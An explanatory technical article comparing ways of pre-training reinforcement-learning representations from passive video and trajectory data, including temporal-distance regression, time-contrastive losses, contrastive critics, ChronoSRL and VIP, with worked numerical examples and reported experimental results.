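# Pre-training representations for reinforcement learning from passive data: goal-conditioned and temporal-distance objectives compared

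## What passive data, value functions and temporal distance are

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions from a numerical reward. The agent usually needs a lot of experience with rewards attached, which is hard to collect. Recordings of behaviour are easier to get, such as web video of people doing chores, logs of human drivers, or old runs of a robot. Passive data means recorded sequences of states or images without rewards. Pre-training on passive data tries to learn a useful representation before the agent begins its real task. A representation, also called features, is a vector φ(s) that a neural network, the encoder, computes from a state or image s.

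One family of methods trains the encoder to predict how many steps it takes to get from one state to another, or how likely an agent is to get there at all. The resulting features should suit tasks where the agent must reach a given state. It is less clear that they suit reward-specified tasks, where the agent is given an arbitrary reward function.

### Reward, value and what recordings lack

At each step the agent observes a state s and takes an action a, and the environment returns a reward r and a next state s′. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. A good policy earns a high return, which is the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ (between 0 and 1) once for every step of delay. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the example of γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so discounting favours the quicker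 route to a reward.

The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. Q(s,a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. The distinction matters for passive data because V alone does not yield a policy. An agent with Q can take the action with the highest value, but an agent with only V also has to know where each action leads.

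Offline reinforcement learning trains on a fixed dataset with no further interaction, but that dataset records the state, action, reward and next state (s, a, r, s′) for each step. Passive data lacks the actions and rewards. Without rewards, the return can't be computed, and without actions, the data doesn't show which action led to which next state. Ghosh, Bhateja and Levine (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Passive Data via Latent Intentions*, add that such recordings often show an agent whose body and aims differ from those of the agent being trained.

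Passive data comes in two kinds, which papers do not always distinguish. Action-free passive data consists only of observations. Human video is the standard example, and Ghosh and colleagues use the term "passive data" only for this kind. Reward-free trajectories, such as a robot's own logs, also include actions. *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Opryshko, Quan and colleagues, 2025) and *Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) both use this second kind. When the dataset includes actions, a policy for reaching goals can be learned directly from it. Without them, pre-training can only produce functions of states, and the agent later needs other data that includes actions. Missing actions also make it harder to separate the effects of the agent's actions from exogenous noise, meaning changes in the observations that its actions do not affect,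 such as traffic passing behind a robot.

Removing the annotations from a dataset can make it passive. For one experiment, Ghosh and colleagues did this to a public dataset of a simulated ant robot in a maze. This is a fair test of learning without actions, but a much easier one than web video because the body, the camera and the maze all stay the same.

### Values that count steps

If the data has no reward, the simplest way to define one is to choose a goal state g and reward reaching it. The goal-conditioned value function V(s,g) is the expected return from s when the task is to reach g. The temporal distance d(s,g) is the smallest number of steps needed to get from s to g. In a deterministic environment, where the same action in the same state always has the same result, each determines the other.

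Suppose the agent receives 1 on arrival and 0 everywhere else, and that arrival ends the episode. The best policy takes the shortest route, so the single reward comes after d steps and discounting shrinks it d times:

V = γ^d

For d = 3 and γ = 0.9, that is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. This value depends on the episode ending at the goal. If the agent could stay there and collect 1 at every step, the value would be γ^d/(1−γ), or 7.29.

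The other common convention charges the agent −1 for every step until it arrives. The return is then −(1 + γ + … + γ^(d−1)), a geometric series with the sum

V = −(1−γ^d)/(1−γ)

For the same three steps this gives −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = −2.71. The distance can be recovered from either value, using d = log V / log γ for the arrival reward and d = log(1 + (1−γ)V) / log γ for the step penalty. Since 1 + 0.1 × (−2.71) = 0.729, which is the arrival-reward value, the two conventions carry the same information on different scales. Park and colleagues nevertheless found that the step penalty worked better in practice.

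Although V determines d in theory, a d computed from a trained network's V is only somewhat trustworthy for short distances and much less so for long ones. With γ = 0.9, a goal 50 steps away has an arrival value of 0.005 and a goal 60 steps away has 0.002, so a tiny error in V becomes a large error in d. A γ closer to 1 moves the problem to longer distances but does not remove it. Opryshko and colleagues converted the values of several trained agents back into steps and checked the triangle inequality, the rule that going from a to c cannot take longer than going from a to b and then from b to c. Among triplets of states that were all close together by the predicted distance, the average violation was between 0.002 and 3.1 steps, depending on the agent. Over all triplets, it was 575 to 588 steps.

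Chance also breaks the link between value and temporal distance. *GTRL* (2026) defines the value as the expectation of γ^T, where T is the arrival time and γ^T counts as zero if the agent never arrives, so a low value can mean that the trip is long or that arrival is unlikely. In an example from *ChronoSRL* (2026), two actions both take exactly 200 steps when they succeed, but one succeeds in 90% of attempts and the other in 10%. A measure of travel time alone ranks them equally, although the first has nine times the value. Converting their values to distances with d = log V / log γ and γ = 0.99 gives about 210 and 429 steps, but every successful trip takes 200. Much of the literature therefore assumes a deterministic environment, an assumption that real video does not satisfy.

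Temporal distance can differ by direction. For example, a glass can be broken in a moment but is much harder to restore. A distance that obeys the triangle inequality but may differ by direction is called a quasimetric. Methods such as HILP, which place states so that straight-line distance approximates d, have to treat both directions alike. Temporal distance is also not the same as the recorded time gap, which is the number of steps between two states in one recorded trajectory. The gap depends on the data-collecting policy, meaning whoever or whatever produced the recordings. If a person stops to answer the phone on the way to the kitchen, the recorded gap might be several minutes even though the temporal distance is a few seconds.

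### Getting the value out of recordings

The made-up reward needs a goal, and any state in the recordings can serve as one. This is called hindsight relabelling. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for agents that collect their own experience, and gives the example of a hockey player who misses the net to the right. The shot would have succeeded if the net had been further to the right, so the player can still learn from it how to send the puck to that spot. Relabelling is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent takes but not how the environment responds to them.

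A toy problem in Hindsight Experience Replay shows how much relabelling can help. Each action flips one bit in a row of n bits, and the agent receives a reward of −1 per step until the row matches a target. A standard Q-learning agent solved the problem only up to 13 bits. With relabelling, the same agent solved it up to 50 bits, a length at which random exploration would almost never reach the target.

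Passive data takes the idea a bit further, since nobody needs to know what goal the recorded agent had, or whether it had one. Opryshko and colleagues point out that the reward then depends only on whether the recording has reached the chosen frame. The drawback, as *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) explains, is that relabelled data is off-policy. An agent pursuing the new goal would often have acted differently, so the learning rule has to handle behaviour that was not aimed at that goal.

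Temporal-difference (TD) learning can combine parts of different recordings, which the literature calls stitching. It trains the value estimate at state s towards r + γV(s′), the immediate reward plus the discounted estimate at the next state, instead of waiting for the outcome of the whole recording. Suppose states 3, 2 and 1 form a corridor leading to a goal with a fixed value of 1, there are no other rewards, and γ = 0.9. The first sweep of updates gives state 1 the value 0.9, the second gives state 2 the value 0.81, and the third gives state 3 the value 0.729, which is correct for three steps. If one recording goes from 3 to 2 and stops, and another goes from 2 to the goal, TD learning still arrives at 0.729 for state 3, although neither recording contains the full trip.

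TD learning bases each estimate on other estimates, so errors can spread. Monte Carlo estimation instead uses the recorded outcome directly, so it tends to measure distances under the data-collecting policy. *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (2025) notes that Monte Carlo methods often outperform their Q-learning counterparts. It is therefore unclear whether estimating those distances instead of the shortest ones hurts performance more than the compounding errors of TD learning.

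Plain TD learning on recordings has the same problem with habits, since it averages over whatever the recorded agents did next. The usual remedy is expectile regression, a form of squared-error regression that weights an error by τ when the target lies above the estimate and by 1−τ when it lies below. Suppose half the recordings that pass through a state reach the goal in 1 step and the other half take 11, so the temporal distance is 1. At γ = 0.9 the targets are 0.9 and 0.31. With τ = 0.5 the estimate is their mean, 0.61, which converts to 4.7 steps. With τ = 0.9 it is 0.84, or 1.6 steps, and with τ = 0.99 it is 0.894, or 1.06 steps. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) prove in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* that the estimate approaches the best outcome in the data as τ approaches 1.

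Expectile regression on next states can overestimate values because it gives more weight to high targets, whether they result from a good choice or from luck. For example, if a state's only available action reaches the goal 10% of the time and otherwise fails for good, the state's true value at γ = 0.9 is 0.09, but expectile regression with τ = 0.9 returns 0.45. Kostrikov and colleagues avoid this error by learning Q with an ordinary average over next states and applying the asymmetric weights only across actions. That fix needs recorded actions, so methods for action-free video mostly have to accept the overestimates or assume that luck plays little part.

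All the pieces fit in one line. *ChronoForest* (2026), a planning method, trains its distance estimate by minimising the expectile loss of

−1 + γV(s′,g) − V(s,g)

over recorded pairs (s, s′) and goals g, with 0 in place of −1 when s is already the goal. There is no action anywhere in it and no reward from outside. The paper is careful not to claim that the result equals the true step count.

### Three uses for the features

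After pre-training, the encoder can enter a later task in quite different ways.

The simplest way to use a pretrained encoder is to freeze it and feed its output to a new policy or value function in place of the raw image. The new policy or value function then cannot recover any information the encoder discarded. Park and colleagues use a variant in which the features describe the goal, and the policy receives φ(g) as an input. Some methods can act on a new reward with no further training, which is called zero-shot reinforcement learning. One way to do this is with successor features, which are the expected discounted sums of future features.

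Alternatively, the pre-trained network supplies the initial weights, and training on the task then updates them. Ghosh and colleagues initialize an offline agent's value function this way and keep the pre-training loss as a penalty so that the features do not drift too far. Missing features are less serious with this approach because the network can learn them from the task data.

The remaining use of the distance is as a reward, so that the agent earns more the closer its current state is to a goal image in feature space. This is useful when the task's own reward is zero almost everywhere. Of all the uses, it also needs the distance to be most accurate, since an agent that maximises a reward will find the places where the reward is wrong. Murphy describes a safer version, potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the task's reward. With Φ set to minus the distance, this shifts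 the total reward by a constant and does not change the best policy. Replacing the task's reward with the distance may change the best policy.

Success in one of these uses is not evidence of success in the others. A robot's exact coordinates in a maze are an excellent policy input, but straight-line distance to the goal is a poor reward because the line can pass through walls. The temporal distance to one fixed goal is a single number that gives a perfect reward for reaching that goal but is nearly useless as an input for any other task. Initial weights may help only because they speed up training, even when the frozen features lack information the task needs.

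The same caution applies to the linear probe, a linear model fitted on frozen features to test what information can easily be read from them. Ghosh and colleagues probed several sets of features for the optimal value of a task in a large ant maze. Features from a contrastive method, which matches each state with later states of the same recording, were competitive with the best. But an agent initialized with that method's weights scored 0.06 in the maze, compared with 0.18 ± 0.11 over five runs without pre-training.

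## Learning from recorded time gaps in trajectories

Several methods train directly on recorded time gaps, without temporal-difference learning or expectile regression. Their features therefore reflect how long the data-collecting policy took to travel between states, which is close to the temporal distance only if the policy usually took a direct route.

### Predicting the number of steps

The simplest method is regression. In *VLD* (Visual Learned Distance), Milikic, Patel and Frey (2025) trained a network to predict the number of steps between a robot's current camera image and a goal image. For frames i and j of one video, the target is j − i, capped at 100. Pairs from two different videos also get a target of 100, which is a guess, but it stops the network from predicting that unrelated scenes are close together.

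One image often can't settle the matter, since the kitchen may be next door or a floor down. The network therefore also outputs a confidence c between 0 and 1, and the loss for each pair is

−log[ c · N(j−i; t, narrow) + (1−c) · N(j−i; t, wide) ]

where t is the predicted step count and N is a bell curve centred on it. With a low c the wide curve dominates, so a large error on a hopeless pair costs little. This loss ordered frames better than squared error in five of six simulated test settings and tied in the sixth.

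Milikic and colleagues trained on about 3,000 hours of simulated walks, internet walking videos and robot logs, all resampled so that neighbouring frames are about 0.25 m apart. The number of steps between two frames therefore measures the distance travelled, which includes detours but not pauses.

Milikic and colleagues scored the predictions with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 if the predicted distance falls steadily on the way to the goal and about 0 if the order is random. In unseen simulated homes, the full model scored 0.82 over the last 20 steps and 0.61 over the last 100. A model trained on real footage alone scored 0.10 and 0.07, because it predicted nearly the same number for everything. They attribute this to the aimless walking in the videos, whereas a program generated the simulated walks by following the shortest path to an object. This fits the general worry about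 recorded gaps, but it can't be the whole explanation, because adding the real footage to the simulated training data raised the score on real walking videos over 50 steps from 0.44 to 0.69. The footage evidently contains a usable signal that the model didn't learn from the footage alone.

In the navigation test, the policy's only information about the goal was the predicted distance. It had trained in simulation on true distances with added noise that imitated the predictor's errors, such as larger errors when the goal was out of view. With the predicted distance, it reached the goal in 58.7% of episodes in one set of scanned buildings and 76.2% in another. Imperfect perception lowered these rates from the 90.2% and 92.2% it achieved with the noisy simulated distances. The choice of noise also made a large difference, as a policy trained with generic noise dropped to 4.9% and 11.5% when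 given the predicted distance.

A competing system trained end to end on images did better in simulation, at 71.6% and 91.1%. But on a real wheeled robot, the learned distance succeeded in 22 of 25 trials and the competitor in 15. Five of the seven extra successes came from a single route. On the other four, the score was 17 to 15 out of 20, which is too close to conclude much.

VLD learns a distance but hardly a representation. Its image encoder is a frozen general-purpose vision network, and the layers trained on step counts take two images together and output a distance and a confidence, so training produces no new φ(s) that a reward-specified task could use. Contrastive methods do produce one, because they encode each frame separately and train the vectors to be close or far apart.

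### Near frames together, far frames apart

Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017), in *Time-Contrastive Networks*, trained an encoder f on triplets of video frames. In the version for a single camera, the steps are:

1. Pick any frame as the anchor, a.
2. Pick a positive, p, within 0.2 seconds of the anchor.
3. Pick a negative, n, from the same video but more than 0.4 seconds away.
4. Adjust the encoder to lower the loss

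max( ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + α, 0 )

The margin α is 0.2. If the squared distance is 0.3 to the positive and 0.4 to the negative, the loss is 0.1. Once the negative's squared distance reaches 0.5, the loss is zero and the triplet has no further effect. Frames one second and one minute away are both negatives, so any finer measure of temporal distance has to come from many overlapping triplets. The time cutoff for negatives is also a free choice. *Multi-View Masked World Models for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (2023) used negatives at least 30 time steps from the anchor in its own comparison.

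The main version of Sermanet and colleagues' method needs two cameras. The positive is the frame that the other camera took at the same instant, so the encoder has to ignore the viewpoint while still separating moments. Using about 11 minutes of video of people pouring drinks, Sermanet and colleagues matched frames to their nearest neighbours in another video and checked whether attributes agreed, such as whether liquid was flowing. The error was 24.3% with one camera and 21.4% with two, against 54.2% for random matching. The second camera helped more when they measured how well the matched frames lined up in time. The single-camera version had an error of 25.8%, barely better than random matching at 28.1%, while two cameras gave 18.8%.

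The same gap appeared in a robot experiment. The arm received a higher reward the closer its camera image was, in feature space, to a human demonstration of pouring. With the two-camera features, it learned to pour after 10 rounds of 10 attempts, but it failed with the single-camera ones. The weaker, single-camera version is the relevant one here because ordinary passive video has one camera.

Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022), in *R3M*, moved the idea to Ego4D, a collection of more than 3,500 hours of everyday human activity. They sample three frames i < j < k from one clip and one frame from another clip. With S as minus the distance between two feature vectors, the loss is

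−log[ e^S(i,j) / ( e^S(i,j) + e^S(i,k) + e^S(i,other) ) ]

Suppose the distances from frame i are 1 to frame j, the nearer frame in time, 2 to the farther one and 3 to the frame from the other clip. The fraction is 0.368 / (0.368 + 0.135 + 0.050) = 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. The loss falls as frame j moves closer to frame i or the other two move away. It depends on the order of the frames but not on the number of steps between them, so a frame counts as "near" because the sample includes another that is farther away in time.

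R3M also learns from language. Each clip comes with a short description, and a small network scores how well the change from the first frame to a later one completes the described action. Training makes the score higher for later frames than for earlier ones, and higher for the right description than for a wrong one. This favours features for the objects that people mention, such as an apple and a plate, but it means that R3M uses human annotation as well as passive data. The last term in the objective is a small penalty on the size of the features.

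In simulated imitation learning, where a policy copies demonstrated actions, dropping the language term from R3M lowered its average success rate from 62.4% to 53.2%. Dropping the penalty that encourages sparse features lowered it by only three points. Nair and colleagues also trained MoCo, a contrastive method that matches altered copies of one image and ignores time, on the same Ego4D frames. MoCo scored 42.0% on kitchen tasks and 54.9% on tasks for a robot hand, while R3M without language scored 47.2% and 45.6%, a slightly lower average. On these tasks, the time-contrastive loss shows no clear advantage over MoCo's loss. All of R3M's tests, including those on a real arm, used imitation, and Nair and colleagues caution that reinforcement learning may need different features.

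### Why a contrastive critic is a value function

These losses leave it unclear what quantity the distances estimate. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, made that quantity precise by changing how they draw the positives. For a recorded state s and action a, they draw a random delay, with each delay γ times as likely as the one a step shorter. The positive is the state after that delay in the same trajectory, which is about 100 steps ahead on average when γ = 0.99. The negative is a future state of a randomly chosen state and action.

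Two encoders produce a score f(s,a,g) = φ(s,a)·ψ(g), called the critic. Training raises the probability σ(f) = 1/(1+e^−f) for positives and lowers it for negatives. Write p(g|s,a) for the chance that the delayed future state is g, and p(g) for the chance that a negative is g. Positives and negatives are equally common, so the best possible classifier gives the probability

σ(f) = p(g|s,a) / ( p(g|s,a) + p(g) )

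Solving for f gives

f(s,a,g) = log[ p(g|s,a) / p(g) ]

If g makes up 1% of future states overall but 5% of those that follow s and a, the critic's value is log 5 ≈ 1.61. If g makes up only 0.2% of the states that follow s and a, the value is log 0.2 ≈ −1.61.

If the agent earns a reward of 1−γ for each step it spends at g, being there after t steps contributes (1−γ)γ^t to the return, which is also the probability of drawing a delay of t. The expected return is therefore p(g|s,a), so e^f is a goal-conditioned Q-function divided by p(g). For a fixed goal, this division does not change which action is best, because p(g) is the same for every action. When different goals are compared, however, a rarely visited state gets a higher score than a common one of equal value.

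This Q-function is for the policy that collected the data. If the recordings mix several behaviours, the critic averages over what they did after the action a. An agent that picks the best action under f gains about one step of policy improvement over the recordings, and a fixed dataset allows no second step. Each training pair also comes from a single recording. In the corridor example, with one recording from state 3 to state 2 and another from state 2 to the goal, temporal-difference learning found the correct value for state 3, but the exact contrastive solution gives it a value of zero because no recording that visits state 3 reaches the goal.

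In practice the method did better than this example suggests. Eysenbach and colleagues tested it offline on six simulated ant-maze datasets, and it beat implicit Q-learning, Kostrikov and colleagues' TD method, on five of them. On the two datasets from the largest maze, it succeeded 48.6% and 54.1% of the time, compared with 39.6% and 47.5% for implicit Q-learning. The comparison is not quite even, because the Q-learning agent had no relabelled goals. Still, the results suggest that networks can generalise across recordings to some extent without TD updates.

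The full method needs recorded actions. Without them, the same procedure yields log[ p(g|s) / p(g) ], the state value under the data-collecting policy on a log scale. Learning this value still trains features, but the value cannot be used to choose an action. Eysenbach and colleagues studied only goal-reaching tasks and left arbitrary rewards as an open question.

It is tempting to use −f as a distance between states, but the distance from a state to itself would then generally not be zero. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, fix this by subtracting that leftover amount:

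d(s,g) = f(g,g) − f(s,g) = log[ p(g|g) / p(g|s) ]

The p(g) term cancels, so the distance is log(p(g|g) / p(g|s)). If g makes up 20% of the discounted future from g and 5% of the discounted future from s, the distance is log 4 ≈ 1.39. If the agent can wait at the goal and reliably reaches it from s after H steps, then p(g|g) = 1 and p(g|s) = γ^H, so the distance is −H log γ, which is proportional to the travel time.

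This distance also obeys the triangle inequality, even in environments with chance. The proof rests on the fact that going through a waypoint w is only one of the ways to reach g:

p(g|s) ≥ p(w|s) · p(g|w) / p(w|w)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives d(s,g) ≤ d(s,w) + d(w,g). This inequality holds for exact probabilities, but features fitted to short recordings may violate it unless the network enforces it. Myers and colleagues call the underlying features contrastive successor features. *Can a MISL Fly?* (2024) uses the same name for a different algorithm, which learns skills from the agent's own exploration.

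### When the features identify the recording

If all negatives come from other recordings, an encoder can succeed without learning anything about time. *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning* (Ziarko, Bortkiewicz et al., 2025) reports this problem in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled maze. Each recording has its own wall layout, so the encoder learned to recognise the walls, and its accuracy at telling positives from negatives rose to nearly 100% almost at once. But distances in feature space correlated poorly with the number of steps between states, and a two-dimensional plot of the features showed a tight, separate cluster for each recording.

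The log ratio explains why. Let c be the context, meaning whatever stays constant within a recording. For two states with the same context, the best critic splits into

log[ 1 / p(c) ] + log[ p(g|s) / p(g|c) ]

With 100,000 equally common layouts, the first term is 11.5 for every pair of states in the same maze. The second term holds all the information about time, but it is only 0.69 for a state that is twice as likely to follow s as the maze average. The exact solution includes both terms. However, in a batch of 512 pairs, mostly from different mazes, the model can identify the positive from the walls alone. This brings the loss close to zero, so learning the second term can reduce it only slightly further.

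Context can provide a shortcut even when it isn't constant. Each move on a Rubik's Cube leaves many stickers in place, and for well-scrambled cubes Ziarko and colleagues could tell positives from negatives with 90% accuracy just by counting the stickers that differ. Home video probably offers even easier shortcuts, such as the furniture or the lighting.

Ziarko and colleagues address this by putting each trajectory into the batch more than once, usually twice. Some negatives then come from the same recording as the anchor, where context doesn't help tell them apart. Time-Contrastive Networks and R3M already draw negatives from within the video, so a model can't bring either loss to zero using scenery alone. However, Ziarko and colleagues got worse results when all negatives came from the same trajectory.

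To measure the effect, they let an agent try every possible move and take the one that led closest to the solution in feature space, without further search. On the Rubik's Cube, the average solution took 448.7 moves with the remedy and 1,830.3 without it. On the sliding-tile 15-puzzle, it took 82.4 moves with the remedy and 119.5 without it. A network that predicted the step count directly, much as VLD does, needed 1,054.3 moves on the 15-puzzle and failed on the cube. The 15-puzzle recordings were about 150 random moves long, so both contrastive versions found solutions shorter than the trajectories they had learned from. Adding a search algorithm shrank the advantage on the cube, with 63% solved with the remedy and 54% without it. Sokoban remained hard without search even with the remedy, probably because a wrongly pushed box can make a level unsolvable.

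The gain may extend beyond puzzles. On recordings of a simulated robot hand, the rank correlation between feature distance and time to the end of the recording rose from 0.5–0.8 to above 0.9. Ziarko and colleagues say they do not fully understand why. Because the test uses the recorded time gap, a high correlation does not mean that the features capture the shortest route.

However, features that discard the context would work badly for a later task if its reward depends on something that never changed within a recording, such as which room the robot is in or what colour an object is. The puzzle tests could not reveal this problem.

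### Putting the distance on a time scale

A contrastive loss leaves the scale of its distances loose. *ChronoSRL* fixes the scale by combining separation with regression. If the agent took τ steps to reach a goal, training pulls the distance d between the state-action features and the goal features towards

d = −τ log γ

This makes e^−d equal to γ^τ, the discount over τ steps. At γ = 0.999, a goal 200 steps away should be at a distance of 0.2, and one 1,000 steps away at about 1. Here τ is the number of steps until the agent first enters a small region around the goal. If a trajectory passes the goal at step 40 and returns at step 200, τ is 40, so the label excludes the wandering after the first visit.

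A second loss pushes the distance to at least 1 for goals that the agent did not reach within 1,000 steps and for goals taken from other trajectories. Both losses were necessary. Without the second loss, in a maze where the goal lay just behind a wall, the learned distances followed the straight line through the wall instead of the walking time. With both losses, the distances in the hardest ant maze had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the number of steps the agent still needed, although they overestimated that number several-fold.

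The policy maximises a value computed from two other outputs of the network, which predict when the agent will reach the goal and how long it will stay near it. The policy does not act on the distance itself, which does not reflect how often an attempt succeeds.

The experiments covered four mazes for a simulated ant and three tasks for a simulated humanoid, with four runs per setting. The baselines were contrastive reinforcement learning, a variant of it that plans short sequences of actions, and survival reinforcement learning, which predicts the distribution of arrival times. With networks of eight or more layers, ChronoSRL learned fastest on all seven tasks. It typically matched the strongest baseline's final performance after 30 million of the 100 million training steps. In the ant mazes with eight layers, it reached the goal in 98–99% of episodes, while the baselines did so in 34–92%.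 On the open-ground humanoid task, every method reached the goal about equally often, but ChronoSRL was better at staying upright afterwards.

The shaped distances explain only a modest part of this. Learning speed is scored as the average number of steps per 1,000-step episode that the agent spends at the goal, over all of training. In the hardest ant maze, the full method scored 682, compared with 647 without the two distance losses. Adding those losses to survival reinforcement learning helped more, raising its score from 143 to 335. A policy that followed the distance directly scored 70.

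ChronoSRL also learns from the agent's own interaction, with actions recorded. As the policy improves, it takes more direct paths, so the recorded gaps shrink towards the temporal distance. The gaps in a fixed set of recordings do not shrink this way, so the results are only indirect evidence about pre-training on passive data.

ChronoSRL failed on two tasks in which a robot arm has to push an object to a target position. It spent fewer than 100 of 1,000 steps at the goal, while the purely contrastive methods spent several hundred. The object rarely moved early in training, so most relabelled goals were already satisfied at the start. Only 3–4% of the training examples had a reaching time above zero, compared with 9–34% in the walking tasks.

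## VIP: a goal-conditioned value learned from human video

Value-Implicit Pre-training (VIP) learns a value function from the same human video that R3M uses, by treating each clip as an attempt to reach its last frame. *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training* (Ma, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) introduced VIP to give robots a reward as well as features.

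### How the actions drop out

The people in the videos do act, although nobody recorded their muscle commands. Ma and colleagues therefore begin with an offline reinforcement learning problem over unknown human actions. The reward r is −1 at every frame except the goal frame g, where it is 0. The policy should collect as much of this reward as possible while behaving much like the people in the recordings. Let d(o,a) be the share of its discounted time that the policy spends taking action a at frame o, and let d_D(o,a) be the same share in the data. The problem is to maximise

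E_d[ r(o,g) ] − KL( d ‖ d_D )

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two distributions match and grows as they separate.

Nobody can solve this directly without the actions. But a constrained problem of this kind has a dual, which is a second problem with the same optimal value whose unknowns are prices on the constraints. As *Reinforcement Learning via Fenchel-Rockafellar Duality* (2020) explains, the reason to switch is that the second problem may be easier to solve. Here the switch removes the actions:

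1. The constraint is that the time a policy spends at a frame has to match its arrivals there. Time at o equals (1−γ) times the chance of starting at o, plus γ times the arrivals from earlier frames. Attach a price V(o,g) to this rule at every frame.
2. Collect everything that multiplies d(o,a). The result is r(o,g) + γV(o′,g) − V(o,g), which is the temporal-difference error, so the prices work as a value function.
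3. Hold V fixed and maximise over d. For any quantity x, the maximum of E_d[x] − KL(d ‖ d_D) is log E_D[e^x], which is an average over the recordings alone.

It remains to choose the V that minimises

(1−γ)·E[ V(o₀,g) ] + log E_D[ exp( r(o,g) + γV(o′,g) − V(o,g) ) ]

where o₀ is the first frame of a clip and o, o′ are neighbouring frames. The action now matters only through its effect, the next frame o′. If the environment is deterministic, the recording already shows that effect, and the formula needs nothing but pairs of frames.

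The logarithm of an average exponential acts as a soft maximum. If half the pairs have an error of 0 and half have an error of 2, it gives 1.43, between the mean of 1 and the maximum of 2.

*How Far I'll Go* (2022) uses the same kind of dual for data that includes actions, then fits a policy to the resulting values. VIP learns the values but doesn't fit a policy, because the video has no actions.

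### The loss on features

VIP has no separate network for V. It defines the value as minus a distance between features:

V(o,g) = −‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖

Write D(o) for the distance from frame o to the goal frame. The training loss is then

L = (1−γ)·D(o₀) + log mean exp( 1 + γD(o′) − D(o) )

with γ = 0.98. Ma and colleagues' printed formula has the two distances in the exponent the wrong way round. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *TimeRewarder*, noticed that it contradicts the authors' own code, which uses the version above. So does Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *LIV*, a follow-up in which the user can also state the goal in words.

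For each training example, the algorithm takes a random segment of a clip. The first frame is o₀, the last is the goal, and o and o′ are consecutive frames in between. The first term of the loss pulls o₀ towards the goal in feature space, with a weight of only 0.02. The second term penalises a pair if D(o) is less than 1 + γD(o′), that is, if the step from o to o′ did not bring the features about one unit closer to the goal.

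In a clip that reaches its goal in three steps, the exact discounted distances to the goal are 2.94, 1.98 and 1. If the encoder matches them, all the exponents are zero and the loss is 0.02 × 2.94 = 0.059. If it maps every frame to the same point, all distances are zero and the loss is 1, so the loss discourages collapse. Moving only the second frame out to 2.94, level with the first, raises the loss from 0.059 to 0.33, because the stalled step increases the exponential term more than the long jump after it decreases it. This asymmetry spreads the intermediate frames evenly between the start and the goal.

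Time-contrastive learning pulls neighbouring frames together and pushes later ones away. VIP pulls together the two frames that are farthest apart in time, and the order of the rest follows from the condition on neighbouring pairs. Ma and colleagues show that the objective can be written as a contrastive loss, with the goal as the anchor, the first frame as the positive and the pairs in between as negatives. They also prove that if −D equals the optimal value, D falls at every step of a shortest path. In a small test, they trained features with each loss on 100 demonstrations of a robot opening a sliding door, using two feature dimensions so that they could plot the result. VIP's features moved smoothly towards the final frame, while the time-contrastive features had many local minima on the way.

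The version trained on human video does include some explicit repulsion. For every clip, Ma and colleagues add three pairs of neighbouring frames from other videos to the exponential term. When both frames of such a pair are at the same distance D from the goal, the exponent is 1 − 0.02·D. It reaches zero only at D = 50, the discounted penalty for never reaching the goal, so training pushes unrelated scenes far from the goal.

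The loss has a flaw that the three-step clip also exposes. Doubling all three distances lowers it from 0.059 to −0.88. Liu and colleagues prove the general case: for a clip of N steps whose distances are c times the correct ones,

L = 1 − c·γ^N

This falls without limit as c grows, so training can always reduce the loss by scaling up the features. In Liu and colleagues' runs, useful features gave distances that were roughly the correct ones times a constant, though nothing guarantees that. A constant factor doesn't change which of two images is closer to the goal, but it means the distance can't be read as a number of steps. LIV replaces the distance with a scaled cosine similarity, which has a limited range, so scaling up the features can't reduce the loss without limit.

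### Distance to a picture as a reward

To turn the features into a reward, VIP pays the agent for progress towards a goal picture:

R(o,o′) = D(o) − D(o′)

Over an attempt, these rewards add up to the starting distance minus the final distance. With exact discounted distances, the last step before the goal gets a reward of 1 and a step taken with 100 steps to go gets 0.135, so the signal is weaker far from the goal but does not disappear.

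Ma and colleagues note that R equals a distance reward, −(1−γ)D(o′), plus a potential-based shaping term. The optimal policy under R is therefore the same as under the distance reward, and it may not be optimal for the task.

Even on videos of successful robot demonstrations, VIP's distance to the final frame rose instead of falling on 24% of the steps, compared with 32% for R3M and 44% for CLIP, an encoder trained to match photographs with captions. Ma and colleagues also compared VIP's reward with a carefully tuned one that engineers had written for a simulated kitchen. The two correlated strongly on 8 of 12 tasks, with R² as high as 0.95. This standard was generous, since a task counted if the correlation was high from at least one of three cameras.

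### The kitchen experiments

Ma and colleagues trained VIP's encoder on about 72,000 Ego4D clips, containing 4.3 million frames, and then froze it. They tested it in a simulated kitchen, where a robot arm had to complete 12 tasks, such as opening a sliding door. The goal image for each task was the last frame of a demonstration. In the easy setting the arm started near the object, and in the hard setting it started above the edge of the stove. Each task was run with three cameras and three random seeds, making 108 runs per setting. The paper compared VIP with R3M, CLIP and two encoders trained on ImageNet photos, one with labels and one with MoCo. All five encoders used the same network architecture.

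The first test involved no learning on the task. At each step, an optimiser generated 32 sequences of 12 actions, ran them in the simulator and favoured those whose final image was closest to the goal. This setting is easier for any reward, because the robot can test actions in a perfect model of its world. VIP's distance solved about 30% of the tasks and was the only one to make real progress from the hard start. With more sequences per step, its success rate rose to about 44%.

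The strongest competing encoders often did worse with more search. A weak optimiser samples few outcomes, so it rarely finds an image that is close to the goal in feature space when the task is not done. A stronger one finds such images more often and selects actions that lead to them. Ma and colleagues' measurements support this explanation. With several encoders, the arm on average moved away from its pose in the goal image, so the optimiser was raising the reward without even getting the robot into position.

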